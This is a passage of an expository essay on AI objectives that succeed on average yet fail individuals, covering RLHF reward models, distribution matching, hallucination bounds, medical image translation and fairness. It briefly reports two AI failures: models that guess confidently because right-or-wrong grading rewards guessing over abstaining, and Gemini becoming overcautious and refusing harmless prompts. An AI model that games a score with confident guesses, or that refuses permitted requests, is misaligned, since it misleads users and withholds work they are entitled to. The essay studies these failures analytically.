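# Objectives that are right in aggregate but indefensible for individuals

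## How a target can be met for a population and fail a person

Developers usually set and check an AI system's aims with figures that summarize many uses, such as an average rating, a total benefit, an error rate, or how closely the system's outputs match a population's opinions. A system can meet such a target and still give a particular person an output that nobody could justify to that person. Research on this failure draws on machine learning, voting theory and moral philosophy.

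A small sum shows the conflict. Suppose 100 people put the same question to a chatbot that has two possible responses. The popular response benefits 99 of them by +1 each and costs the remaining person 50. The neutral response leaves everyone at 0. The popular response has a total of 99 − 50 = 49, or 0.49 per person, so a developer who wants the highest total or average must choose it. A developer who refuses any response that costs someone more than 10 must choose the neutral one. (The sum presupposes that gains and losses to different people fit on one scale, which is open to dispute.)

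The 49 is the score on an aggregate objective: a target defined over many cases or people together, such as an average, a total or a distribution. The refusal to cost anyone more than 10 is a per-case constraint: a limit that every single output must satisfy, whatever the average is. A case is one occasion on which the system produces an output for or about someone, for example one prompt and its response. Write $\pi$ for the policy, the rule by which a system responds to each possible input, possibly at random. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a response, and $u_i(x,y)$ what that response is worth to person $i$. Then:

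$$\text{Aggregate objective:}\quad \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{i,x,y}\big[u_i(x,y)\big]$$

$$\text{Per-case constraint:}\quad u_i(x,y)\ge -b\quad\text{for every } i, x, y \text{ that can occur under } \pi$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expectation, an average that weights each combination by how often it occurs, and $b$ is the largest tolerable loss. One term in the expectation can fall by any amount if the others rise enough to offset it, but no gain elsewhere can make up for a breach of the constraint. A developer can also combine the two by looking for the highest average among the policies that stay within the limit.

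### What the average runs over

In the chatbot example, the average is taken over people, and gains to the rest hide one person's loss. An average over prompts can hide consistent failure on one topic. A medical assistant that answers 990 of 1,000 equally common questions well scores 99 percent. If the other ten all concern one rare disease, patients who have it get bad answers every time they ask about it. In safety scores, many harmless responses can likewise offset a dangerous one, an effect sometimes called safety compensation.

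Language models also generate their responses partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. A policy that always scores 0.9 has the same average as one that scores 1 on 99% of responses and −9 on the other 1%, but a person who receives a −9 response does not benefit from the better ones.

Finally, an objective can average over time. Reinforcement learning, the training of a system by trial and error to collect reward, often multiplies each future reward by a discount factor for every step of delay. At a factor of 0.9, a loss of 50 that arrives forty steps later counts for about 0.74 now, so a gain of 1 today outweighs it. Language-model training tends to leave out the later loss altogether. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the standard set-up treats one prompt and one response as a complete episode with no discounting, so a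 loss that appears in next week's conversation is not counted. The same person may receive both the gain and the loss, but the two still have to be weighed against each other. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that adding up preferences across the stages of a life requires weights for past, present and future selves, and that these weights have no obvious source.

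### Three senses of "indefensible"

An output is unendorsed when no member of the group behind it would have chosen it. For example, half a committee asks to meet on Monday and half on Friday, and a scheduling assistant averages the requests and books Wednesday, which nobody requested. *Inclusive Artificial Intelligence* (Arumugam, Dong and Van Roy, 2023) defines the "population choice distribution" $\overline{P}(y\mid x)$ as the probability that a randomly drawn member of the population, free to pick any response to prompt $x$, would pick $y$. Formally, an output is unendorsed when this probability is zero.

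A system can produce outputs that nobody wanted and still satisfy unanimity, a standard requirement in social choice, the theory of turning many people's preferences or judgments into one collective decision. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) defines unanimity as the requirement that if every voter prefers $a$ to $b$, the voting rule must also rank $a$ above $b$. The Wednesday meeting meets this requirement because the Monday half prefers Wednesday to Friday and the Friday half prefers Wednesday to Monday, so no other proposed day is better for everyone.

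An output is rejectable if the person it affects has a stronger objection to it than anyone has to some available alternative. One example is a navigation app routing all through traffic past one bedroom window to save each of ten thousand drivers a few seconds. The idea comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any principles that no one could reasonably reject. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) gives a natural reading of the test: someone can reasonably reject a principle only when the largest complaint against it exceeds anyone's complaint against the alternative. The test compares complaints one person at a time. In the chatbot example, the largest complaint against the popular response is 50 and the largest against the neutral one is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*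 entry explicitly states that the 99 small complaints do not add up to a bigger one.

Scanlon's test applies to principles, so an objection to a single output is treated as an objection to the rule that permits such outputs. According to *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), a valid objection must be personal, individual and generic. A generic objection is made on behalf of anyone who might be in the same position. The resident behind the bedroom window can therefore cite lost sleep, but not a private dislike of delivery vans. Defenders of the person-by-person comparison base it on the separateness of persons, the idea that a benefit to one person does not compensate another.

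An output is unjustified when the facts of the individual case do not support it, whatever is true of the population. Suppose a model flags a car as carrying drugs because cars of that make on that road often do, but this car is carrying groceries. Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, asks whether such a prediction, from a model known to be 80 percent accurate, gives police probable cause to search. The 80 percent describes the model's record over many cars. Courts have consistently found this kind of statistical likelihood not individualized enough when it came from people. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes a duty of care under which a decision-maker, before acting on such a rule, should ask how much the rule takes into account about this person, how uncertain its result is, and how much harm a mistake would do.

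These failures can occur separately. Nobody chose the Wednesday meeting, but no committee member minds it more than half of them would mind the day the other half prefers, and the facts support the booking if the room is free. The route past the window is faster and all the drivers would choose it, so the resident's objection is the only thing wrong with it. If a grading system gives a pupil an A because most pupils at her school earn one, when her own paper deserved a C, the grade's only fault is that it is unjustified, since she would have chosen the A herself and has no complaint.

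### Was the measurement wrong, or the aggregate?

Many well-known failures of AI systems have a simpler cause. The developer optimizes a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quantity they care about. For example, a developer who wants satisfied readers but can only count clicks gets a system that produces clicks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that researchers typically describe misaligned goals this way, as a mismatch between the utility function a system has learned and the one people intended, and then propose a closer match as the remedy.

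A proxy that matched the intended quantity more closely would not help the user who loses 50. To tell whether the proxy or the aggregate is at fault, we can ask whether the objection would remain if the developer could measure the intended quantity perfectly and maximise it. If it would, the aggregate is at fault; otherwise, the proxy is. If the intended quantity in the chatbot example is total benefit, perfect measurement still gives 49 against 0, so the system still chooses the popular response and the harmed user still objects. If the loss were 500 instead, the total for the popular response would be −401. A system that still chose that response, perhaps because it counts satisfied users, would fail by its developer's own standard, and better measurement would prevent that failure.

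The answer depends on what the developer intended, so someone can always defend the aggregate by claiming that the true quantity gave severe losses far more weight and that only the measurement was wrong. But the test has no content unless the developer states the quantity before anyone objects. And if one severe loss outweighs any number of small gains, the quantity is a per-case constraint written as a sum, so anyone who defends the aggregate this way has accepted that individual cases need a constraint.

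*Aligned with Whom?*, by Korinek and Balwit, makes a related distinction between direct alignment, where a system accomplishes its operator's goals, and social alignment, which also accounts for the effects on everyone else. This is separate from the distinction between aggregate and individual outcomes. An operator who aims for the welfare of all users, and achieves it in total, has counted the effects on society but may still be responsible for an output that is indefensible to one person.

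### How human feedback becomes a single score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on a reward learned from people's comparisons of responses. It is now one part of what developers do to a language model after its initial training on text, alongside imitation of good examples and training on problems with checkable answers. It matters here because it turns the judgments of many people into one number. The steps are these:

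1. A language model that can already follow instructions writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one.
2. Developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each response a score, so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones.
3. The language model answers further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher average scores.

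For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard one, Lambert gives about 10,000 examples for the preliminary instruction training, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step. That final step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $r$ is the learned score and the expectation runs over prompts and sampled responses. The second term is a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It restrains the optimiser, but it too is an average, and it puts no floor under what any single response may cost someone.

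Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a hidden strength $p>0$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers option $i$ to option $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. With $p=e^{r}$ this becomes

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable.

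*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C), they depend only on differences in a single number, and it doesn't matter which annotator makes the comparison. People regularly violate these assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes preference cycles, which arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. It also reports that when annotators disagree, no finite number of pairwise comparisons can identify how their preferences are distributed. Identifying the distribution requires rankings of three or more responses.

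In the chatbot example, suppose each of the 100 users compares the two responses once and picks the one that is better for them. The popular response wins 99 times, and the best-fitting gap in scores is the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6. The gap is the same whether the dissenter loses half a point, 50 points or 500. Some early projects asked annotators how strongly they preferred a response, on an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert they reduced the answers to a binary signal before training the reward model. Identical data can therefore hide either of two faults. If the dissenter loses 50 points, the reward model ranks the responses correctly by total benefit, and the objection is to judging them by total benefit. If the dissenter loses 500, the ranking is wrong even by that standard.

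A 99 to 1 split is a slightly noisy measurement if all annotators share one taste, but it is a vote if their tastes differ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore calls the formula a social-choice assumption once labelers are heterogeneous. Dai and Fleisig separate two jobs of a reward model, generalising from known preferences to new outputs and deciding how to combine different people's preferences. They found that RLHF research had worked almost exclusively on generalising.

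### Aggregated preferences as the goal of alignment

The practice reflects a common view of what it means to align an AI system with many people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticise this view, describe it as holding that the system should "maximize the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences". On this view, pooling preferences is the goal itself, so a system that pooled them perfectly would have a perfect target.

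The best-known argument for the view comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Assume that every person, and the AI system too, has preferences consistent enough to count as maximising the expected value of some utility function. Assume that they share the same beliefs about what is likely. Assume finally that whenever everyone prefers one prospect to another, so does the system. Harsanyi's theorem then says that the system's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

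$$U(x)=w_1U_1(x)+w_2U_2(x)+\dots+w_nU_n(x)$$

where $x$ is now an outcome. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, because a risk-neutral chooser who did not know which of these people they would turn out to be should give each the same probability.

With equal weights, the popular response wins by 49. Giving the harmed user a weight above 1.98, and everyone else a weight of 1, would reverse the choice. But the theorem fixes the weights independently of the outcome, so the extra weight stays with that particular user. If somebody else loses 50 from the next popular response, their weight is only 1 and the popular response wins again. Fixed weights can't be shifted to whoever is worst off in each case, so they can't give the protection that a per-case constraint does. Anyone who wants that protection has to give up one of the theorem's assumptions, even though each of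 them looks harmless.

The proxy test helps sort the several objections that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise. In one of their examples, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The fault here is in the measurement, because the answers may track enjoyment well and still be poor evidence of what the same users think is right, all things considered. Their example of annotators who are mostly insensitive to some form of discrimination is less clear-cut. If the developer wanted to know how much harm the outputs do, these annotators measured it badly. If the developer wanted the annotators' average opinion, the measurement was accurate, but the people who face that discrimination still object. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also make a deeper objection that would hold even with perfect data. They argue that people's values conflict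 and that a sum of preferences is the wrong thing to align a system with. They would rather use standards suited to each system's role, which the people it affects have negotiated and agreed.

They also warn against confusing a rule for combining data with a standard of what is right. Pooling comparisons amounts, they note, to a voting rule called the Borda count. A developer can pool them because the result is informative, without believing that the pooled preference makes an output right. Some developers already state a different aim. Anthropic says the later training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aimed at behaviour that fits the values in a written constitution. A written standard changes what a score measures, but a developer who trains on the score can still average it over people, prompts and samples.

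## Matching a distribution of texts, opinions or images

Some aggregate objectives contain no score at all. They require only that a model's outputs, taken together, resemble those of a reference population, such as the answers of survey respondents, the sentences in a large body of text, or a collection of real photographs. Distribution fidelity is how closely the frequencies agree. Write $P_M(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P_H(y\mid x)$ for the share of the reference population that gives it. Fidelity is perfect when

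$$P_M(y\mid x)=P_H(y\mid x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ and } y$$

Suppose drivers ask a repair chatbot about a rattle. A loose heat shield causes it in 70% of cars and a worn bearing in the other 30%, and nothing in the drivers' descriptions separates the two. A model that matches these frequencies names the shield in a random 70% of its replies and the bearing in the rest, a strategy psychologists call probability matching. It is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, whereas a model that always names the shield is right 70% of the time. If the more common cause has probability $p$, matching lowers accuracy by $(1-p)(2p-1)$. This loss is zero at $p=0.5$ and reaches its maximum of 12.5 percentage points at $p=0.75$.

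An auditor who compared the chatbot's diagnoses with garage records would find each fault in exactly the same proportion in both. But telling a driver that the bearing is at fault is unjustified, because that diagnosis has a 30% chance of being right and the driver's description supported another with a 70% chance.

Matching does help some drivers whose bearing is worn, though. It gets 30% of them right, while always blaming the shield misleads them all. If those drivers all owned one old make of car, they could fairly object to a policy that never gave them the right diagnosis. A chatbot that names both causes and gives their odds avoids this objection and the one to matching, if its output has room for two answers.

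### Restored images and the doubling of squared error

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that accuracy and realism conflict in image restoration, whatever measure of accuracy is used. An algorithm receives a degraded image $y$, for example a noisy one, and produces a single estimate $\hat x$ of the original $x$. They measure accuracy by distortion, the average dissimilarity between $x$ and $\hat x$, and realism by the distance between the distribution of restored images and that of natural ones. When the two distributions coincide, even the best possible judge can do no better than chance at telling restored images from real ones. They point out that an algorithm could achieve this by ignoring its input and returning real photographs at random.

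For squared error, the best single estimate is the average of all the originals that could have produced the degraded image $y$, weighted by their probability. Averaging sharp images produces a blurred one that usually matches none of the originals. Picking the most probable original avoids the blur, but when Blau and Michaeli added noise to a set of handwritten digits and blank squares, this method chose blanks more often as the noise increased.

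An algorithm can also draw $\hat x$ at random from the possible originals, each with its own probability. This matches the distribution exactly and doubles the squared error. Let $x^*$ be the weighted average. Given $y$, the true original and the drawn one are independent draws from a single distribution whose mean is $x^*$. Their deviations from $x^*$ are therefore uncorrelated and equally large on average, so

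$$\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat x\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|x-x^*\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|\hat x-x^*\|^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\|x-x^*\|^2$$

*Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (2024) credits this result to Blau and Michaeli. We can check it with the rattle example by coding the shield as 1 and the bearing as 0. The best estimate is then 0.7, with a mean squared error of 0.21, while matching has twice that error, 0.42.

A cheaper match is often possible if only the collection as a whole has to look right. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) derives the smallest squared error at each level of realism, in a formula that *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) restates:

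$$D(P)=D^*+\big(\max\{P^*-P,\,0\}\big)^2$$

Here $D^*$ is the error of the averaged images, $P$ is the permitted distance between the distributions of restored and natural images, and $P^*$ is that distance for the averaged images. For example, suppose a single pixel's brightness follows a bell curve with variance 1 and is seen through noise of the same kind and size. The best estimate is half the reading and has an error of 0.5, while random drawing has an error of 1. Multiplying the best estimate by $\sqrt2$ restores the variance to 1, so the distribution matches perfectly, and raises the error to only about 0.59.

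Such an adjustment doesn't help the drivers, whose descriptions are all alike, and it doesn't help if the match has to hold separately for every degraded image. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) proved in *Looks Too Good To Be True* that, under that stricter standard, perfect realism requires at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem, where uncertainty means the spread of the error. In their tests on filling in missing parts of pictures, the algorithms with more realistic output also invented more detail.

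### Sampling an opinion or reporting the split

Questions of opinion often have no correct answer, in which case the accuracy argument against matching does not apply. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to reflect disagreement. It can present the whole range of reasonable answers in one response (Overton pluralism), adopt a given perspective on request (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as a reference population does (distributional pluralism). Distributional pluralism is distribution fidelity with people's answers as the reference. It is well suited to simulating a population, for instance to test a survey before running it, because the researcher reads all the simulated answers and wants unusual ones to appear as often as they would in the population.

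An ordinary user reads only one answer from a model that matches a distribution of opinions. Sorensen and colleagues warn that such a model will voice common opinions more often, even when they are harmful. They suggest restricting the model to a window of reasonable answers, which would add a per-case constraint to the aggregate objective. They also note that randomness is unwelcome where developers need tight control of a model's behaviour, and that nobody has settled whose opinions a general chatbot should match. Rare opinions also matter once a system has many users, because a view that 0.1% of the population holds would reach about 1,000 of every million people who asked.

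Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, use an example in which part of the population is wrong. Drawing on a 2022 survey of American adults, they suppose that 80% of answers hold that Earth is round, 10% hold that it is flat and 10% are unsure. A model that samples from these answers gives about one user in ten the fully confident answer that Earth is flat. If the model instead reports the split, every user reads that most people believe Earth is round and that a minority believes it is flat despite the scientific evidence. Someone who collected thousands of replies from the sampling model could recover the same percentages, but a user who reads only one reply doesn't learn that opinion is split.

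Wagner and Abend would object to sampling even if every opinion were legitimate, because each reader sees only one position. They also object to treating shares of opinion as evidence about the world. A tenth of people believing that the Earth is flat does not make it 10% likely to be flat. Text is an unreliable guide even to what people believe, since writers tend to leave out the obvious. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because few people write that a banana is yellow.

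They propose that models state probabilities in the text of an answer, so that users don't have to infer them from how often each answer comes up. They concede that these stated probabilities are often inaccurate, though better than those researchers derive from the models' internal word probabilities, and that listing the options becomes unwieldy for long outputs. Sorensen and colleagues add that presenting many views can create a false balance if someone misjudges which answers are reasonable. On a factual question, these faults are less serious than giving one user in ten a confident falsehood. Sampling does no comparable harm when a user requests a short story, because nobody relies on the story being true.

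### What recent evaluations measure

Papers on distributional pluralism mostly measure distances between distributions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works on pluralism and related topics that were public by mid-October 2026. One common measure it describes is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of percentages. This equals the share of answers that would have to change for the two sets to match.

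Wu and Bodhwani also constructed examples of errors that may not show up in such a number. Suppose two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model reverses them. The overall split is 50–50 for both the people and the model, so the overall distance is zero, but the distance within each group is 0.6. In another example, 70%, 20% and 10% of people choose three answers, and the model assigns them 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that 10% of people choose. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend separate checks on subgroups and on rare answers. These checks still concern frequencies, and Wu and Bodhwani state that a good match to a population does not guarantee a fitting response for any particular user.

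Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, carried out both kinds of check. Their method has a language model write several perspectives for each of many demographic groups, estimates the answers each perspective would lead to, and averages them. On 28,763 country-question pairs from surveys, it cut the distance to the real answers by 12.8% to 24.5% compared with an earlier method, depending on the language model. For one model they examined more closely, the average distance was 0.21 for whole countries and 0.27 for subgroups. They calculated all these figures from the probabilities a model gave to the answer options, so the test did not involve replies to anybody. They list as a limitation that the task is to estimate a population's answers, not an individual's.

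*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) describes training a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to match the distribution of human answers in two settings. On multiple-choice political questions that the model had not seen, training cut the average distance from the human distribution from 0.22 to 0.13. The other setting used open-ended questions from the game show *Family Feud*. Before training, none of the model's answers matched a recorded human answer on about 30% of the questions. After training, the figure was still 20% on new questions. This measure comes close to counting unendorsed outputs, but it scores a batch of 100 generated answers rather than each answer. Jo does mark individual answers right or wrong in a separate test of general knowledge, used to detect side effects of the training. As one side effect, a model trained on the game-show answers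 lost creative ability.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, also aims directly at matching a distribution. The model learns to predict a large body of text by minimising the average of $-\log P_M$ over that text, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the text's frequencies. For arbitrary facts, a model can match the overall distribution and still be wrong about almost every individual. For example, it may learn that birthdays fall on every day of the year without learning a particular person's birthday. If it then gives a random date, the date fits the population but is right only about once in 365 tries. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates,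 all wrong.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a lower bound on how often such falsehoods occur. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some facts follow no rule, such as who ate which sandwich where. Training text can supply them, but a model cannot work them out.
2. The share of facts in the training text that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how often a further text from the same source would state a fact that the training text lacks. (Alan Turing devised this estimate.)
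3. A calibrated model must therefore give about that much probability to statements outside the training text. Calibrated here means that if we group statements by the probability the model gives them, the model's total for each group agrees with the source's.
4. Among those unseen statements the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, and the model has no basis for telling them apart. Almost all of the probability falls on falsehoods.

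With 99% confidence, this gives

$$\text{rate of false facts}\ \ge\ \text{share seen once}-\text{miscalibration}-\text{small terms}$$

The small terms shrink as the training text grows and as false statements outnumber true ones. If half of all posts about people's lunches appeared only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it described. The proof assumes ideal conditions, with no errors in the training text, at most one fact per document and no prompts.

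Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They did so by comparing generation with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Take a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half are errors drawn evenly from the set $\mathcal{E}$ of all plausible errors. Turn the language model into a judge by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Then

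$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's error rate on the test, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid statements. The term $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted statements.

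If the judge accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so if the judge accepts many errors, the model generates errors often. If the judge rejects valid statements, the training distribution puts some probability outside the accepted set, and a model with a small $\delta$ must put about as much there. Each rejected valid statement has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ under the model, so together they hold at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, and the rest of the model's probability outside the accepted set falls on errors.

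Birthdays satisfy the conditions well, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, we should expect a base model (one that has only been pretrained) to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

They note that the bound makes errors unavoidable only for base models. A system that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would be badly calibrated. They also note that a model that exactly matched an error-free training distribution would make no errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of text. So the errors come from reproducing the overall pattern of a source without its particulars. Kalai and Vempala likewise see no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic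 or about facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the titles of published articles.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, were the first to test the bound experimentally. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the models' output rose from about 0 to about 50%. They then deliberately worsened the models' calibration by repeating a small part of the training data, which made the models overconfident about it. In their experiments, which included modern language models trained on biographies, repeating as little as 5% of the examples cut false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The improvement was statistically significant in six of eight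 configurations. Here developers would get fewer falsehoods by accepting a model that matches its training data less closely.

Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent falsehoods, as Das and Srivastava (2026) proved in *Innovation* within Kalai and Vempala's framework. They define innovation as giving any probability to statements outside the training text. Let $K$ be the largest possible number of facts and $|U|$ the number of unseen statements. The framework treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be facts, so each is a fact with a probability of at most $K/|U|$. A model that innovates therefore produces falsehoods at some rate with a probability of at least $1-K/|U|$. With 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, this bound is 99.9%. A further theorem shows that, with the same numbers, there is a 95% probability that at least 98% of the innovating model's new output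 is false. More training text does not by itself remove the problem if the model still innovates.

The result depends heavily on treating unseen statements alike, which excludes models that can derive new truths from old ones. The framework also counts a statement as false if the source could not contain it, even if it is true. Das and Srivastava tested the idea only on small word-sequence models. They first repeated the set-up of Miao and Kearns, where the rates of innovation and hallucination matched exactly. They then used customer reviews, where a "hallucination" was a text that did not read like a review. They suggest that feedback on outputs could reduce falsehoods without reducing innovation.

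### Why right-or-wrong grading encourages guesses

Later training uses feedback, which moves models away from matching a distribution of texts. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues attribute the falsehoods that remain after this stage to how developers grade answers. On most tests a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, so a model that maximizes its expected score never abstains, however weak its evidence. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

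Developers report accuracy on such a test as an average over questions. Guessing raises that average, but it also means that a user who asks about something obscure gets a confident answer that is probably wrong. Always giving the most likely answer was the better policy for the rattle, where that answer was right 70% of the time. For an unknown birthday, the most likely date is hardly better than a random one, and the only answer the facts support is that the model does not know.

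Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$ and that a wrong answer should cost $t/(1-t)$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. At $t=0.9$ a mistake costs 9 points, so only answers with a better than 90% chance of being right are worth giving. This score is still an average, but a model can maximise it only by observing a limit on every answer. The scheme leaves open how high the limit should be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, which varies with the question and the user, and they regard that as impractical.

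### Tumours that appear and disappear

In medical imaging a matched distribution can change what a doctor sees in one patient's scan. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, studied models that convert one type of MRI brain scan (Flair) into another (T1). They started from 1,700 image slices of synthetic scans, half of them with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. They used three training methods:

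- CycleGAN learns from unmatched collections of the two scan types. It makes the converted scans resemble the target collection, and it also requires that converting a scan back should recover the original.
- A conditional adversarial network has a similar aim but learns from matched pairs of scans of the same slice.
- The third method uses no distribution matching. It minimises the pixel-by-pixel difference between the converted scan and the true T1 scan.

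The researchers trained 33 models, eleven for each method, varying the share of tumour images in the target collection from 0% to 100%. An image classifier with 80% accuracy then stood in for a doctor and judged whether the converted test scans showed a tumour.

The classifier found more tumours in CycleGAN's converted scans when the target collection contained more of them. Training towards healthy images made the model remove tumours from sick patients' scans, and training towards tumour images made it add them to healthy brains, even though the model was also required to recover the original scan. Diagnoses from the conditional network's scans were steadier, although its pixel errors still changed with the mix of images. The pixel-by-pixel method showed the least bias and failed badly only when its training data contained no tumours.

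Cohen and colleagues call their main demonstration a caricature, since few hospitals would train on tumour images alone. But a representative target collection would not remove the underlying fault. If a model deleted a tumour from one patient's scan and added one to another's, the share of scans with tumours would stay the same, so a test of the whole collection could miss both errors. The pixel-by-pixel method is better here because it compares each output with the correct image for that patient. Cohen and colleagues advise against using converted scans for diagnosis without tools to verify them, but do not object to using them as extra training data for other models.

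Later work has made the trade-off easier to control. *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* aims for the smallest squared error among methods whose outputs look real, and *Flow Map Denoisers* is about moving between accuracy and realism. Such methods let a developer choose how much error to accept on average, but a doctor still cannot tell from them whether the shadow in a given scan was there before the restoration. For that, *Looks Too Good To Be True* points to research on masks that highlight the uncertain regions of a restored image.

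### Gemini's historical images

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot found that requests for historical pictures, such as German soldiers of the Second World War, could return people of various ethnicities who were implausible in that setting. Google stopped the chatbot from generating images of people within weeks of launching the feature. In a company post that month, Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for a picture of football players may not want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning had failed to account for prompts that clearly should not show a range. Raghavan said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

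The goal applied to many outputs together, much as statistical parity applies to many decisions about people. It was looser than distribution fidelity because Gemini's pictures did not have to match any particular census, but it could fail in the same way. A more precise measure of diversity across all the pictures would not have helped, because a picture of a soldier in 1943 can raise that measure and still misrepresent the army the user asked about. Under Raghavan's own standard, an open request may call for a range of people, while a request for a specific kind of person or a historical setting should get an accurate picture. In August 2024 Google began restoring Gemini's ability to generate images of people, first for paying users, with a new image model, Imagen 3.

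## Matching a distribution of decisions about people

Statistical parity requires that a decision fall on the same share of every group. A university that admits 20% of its male applicants must also admit 20% of its female applicants. For two groups $S$ and $T$,

$$P(\text{decision}\mid S)=P(\text{decision}\mid T)$$

Distribution fidelity compares a model's outputs with those of a reference population, whereas parity compares groups with each other. An auditor can check either from totals alone.

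Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a standard that compares people instead of groups. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision receive similar treatment. Someone must first define a distance $d(x,y)$ between any two people, from 0 for no relevant difference up to 1. The decision rule $M$ gives each person a probability of each outcome, and these probabilities may differ between two people by no more than their distance:

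$$D\big(M(x),M(y)\big)\le d(x,y)\quad\text{for every pair } x,y$$

If $D$ is total variation distance, two applicants who are 0.1 apart may differ by at most ten percentage points in their chance of an interview. The decision-maker then looks for the rule with the smallest average loss among those that meet this condition. The objective is still an aggregate one, and because the constraint compares pairs of people, it does not guarantee anyone a justified decision. A university that rejects everybody satisfies the constraint, and so does a lottery that gives two equal applicants the same chance but may accept one and reject the other. Dwork and colleagues also admit that obtaining a suitable distance is among the hardest parts of their proposal.

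### Three cases where parity holds

Parity constrains how many members of each group receive a decision, but not which ones. Dwork and colleagues give three examples in which parity holds but the outcome is still "blatantly unfair" to an individual.

One is an honest mistake. Suppose a minority community steers its most talented students into engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the majority does the reverse. A firm that wants talent but is unaware of this pattern selects people with a background in economics, in equal proportions from both groups. It gets the majority's strongest candidates and the minority's weaker ones, and passes over the minority's best engineers. The mistake comes from ignoring group membership, so hiding that information from the firm would not prevent it.

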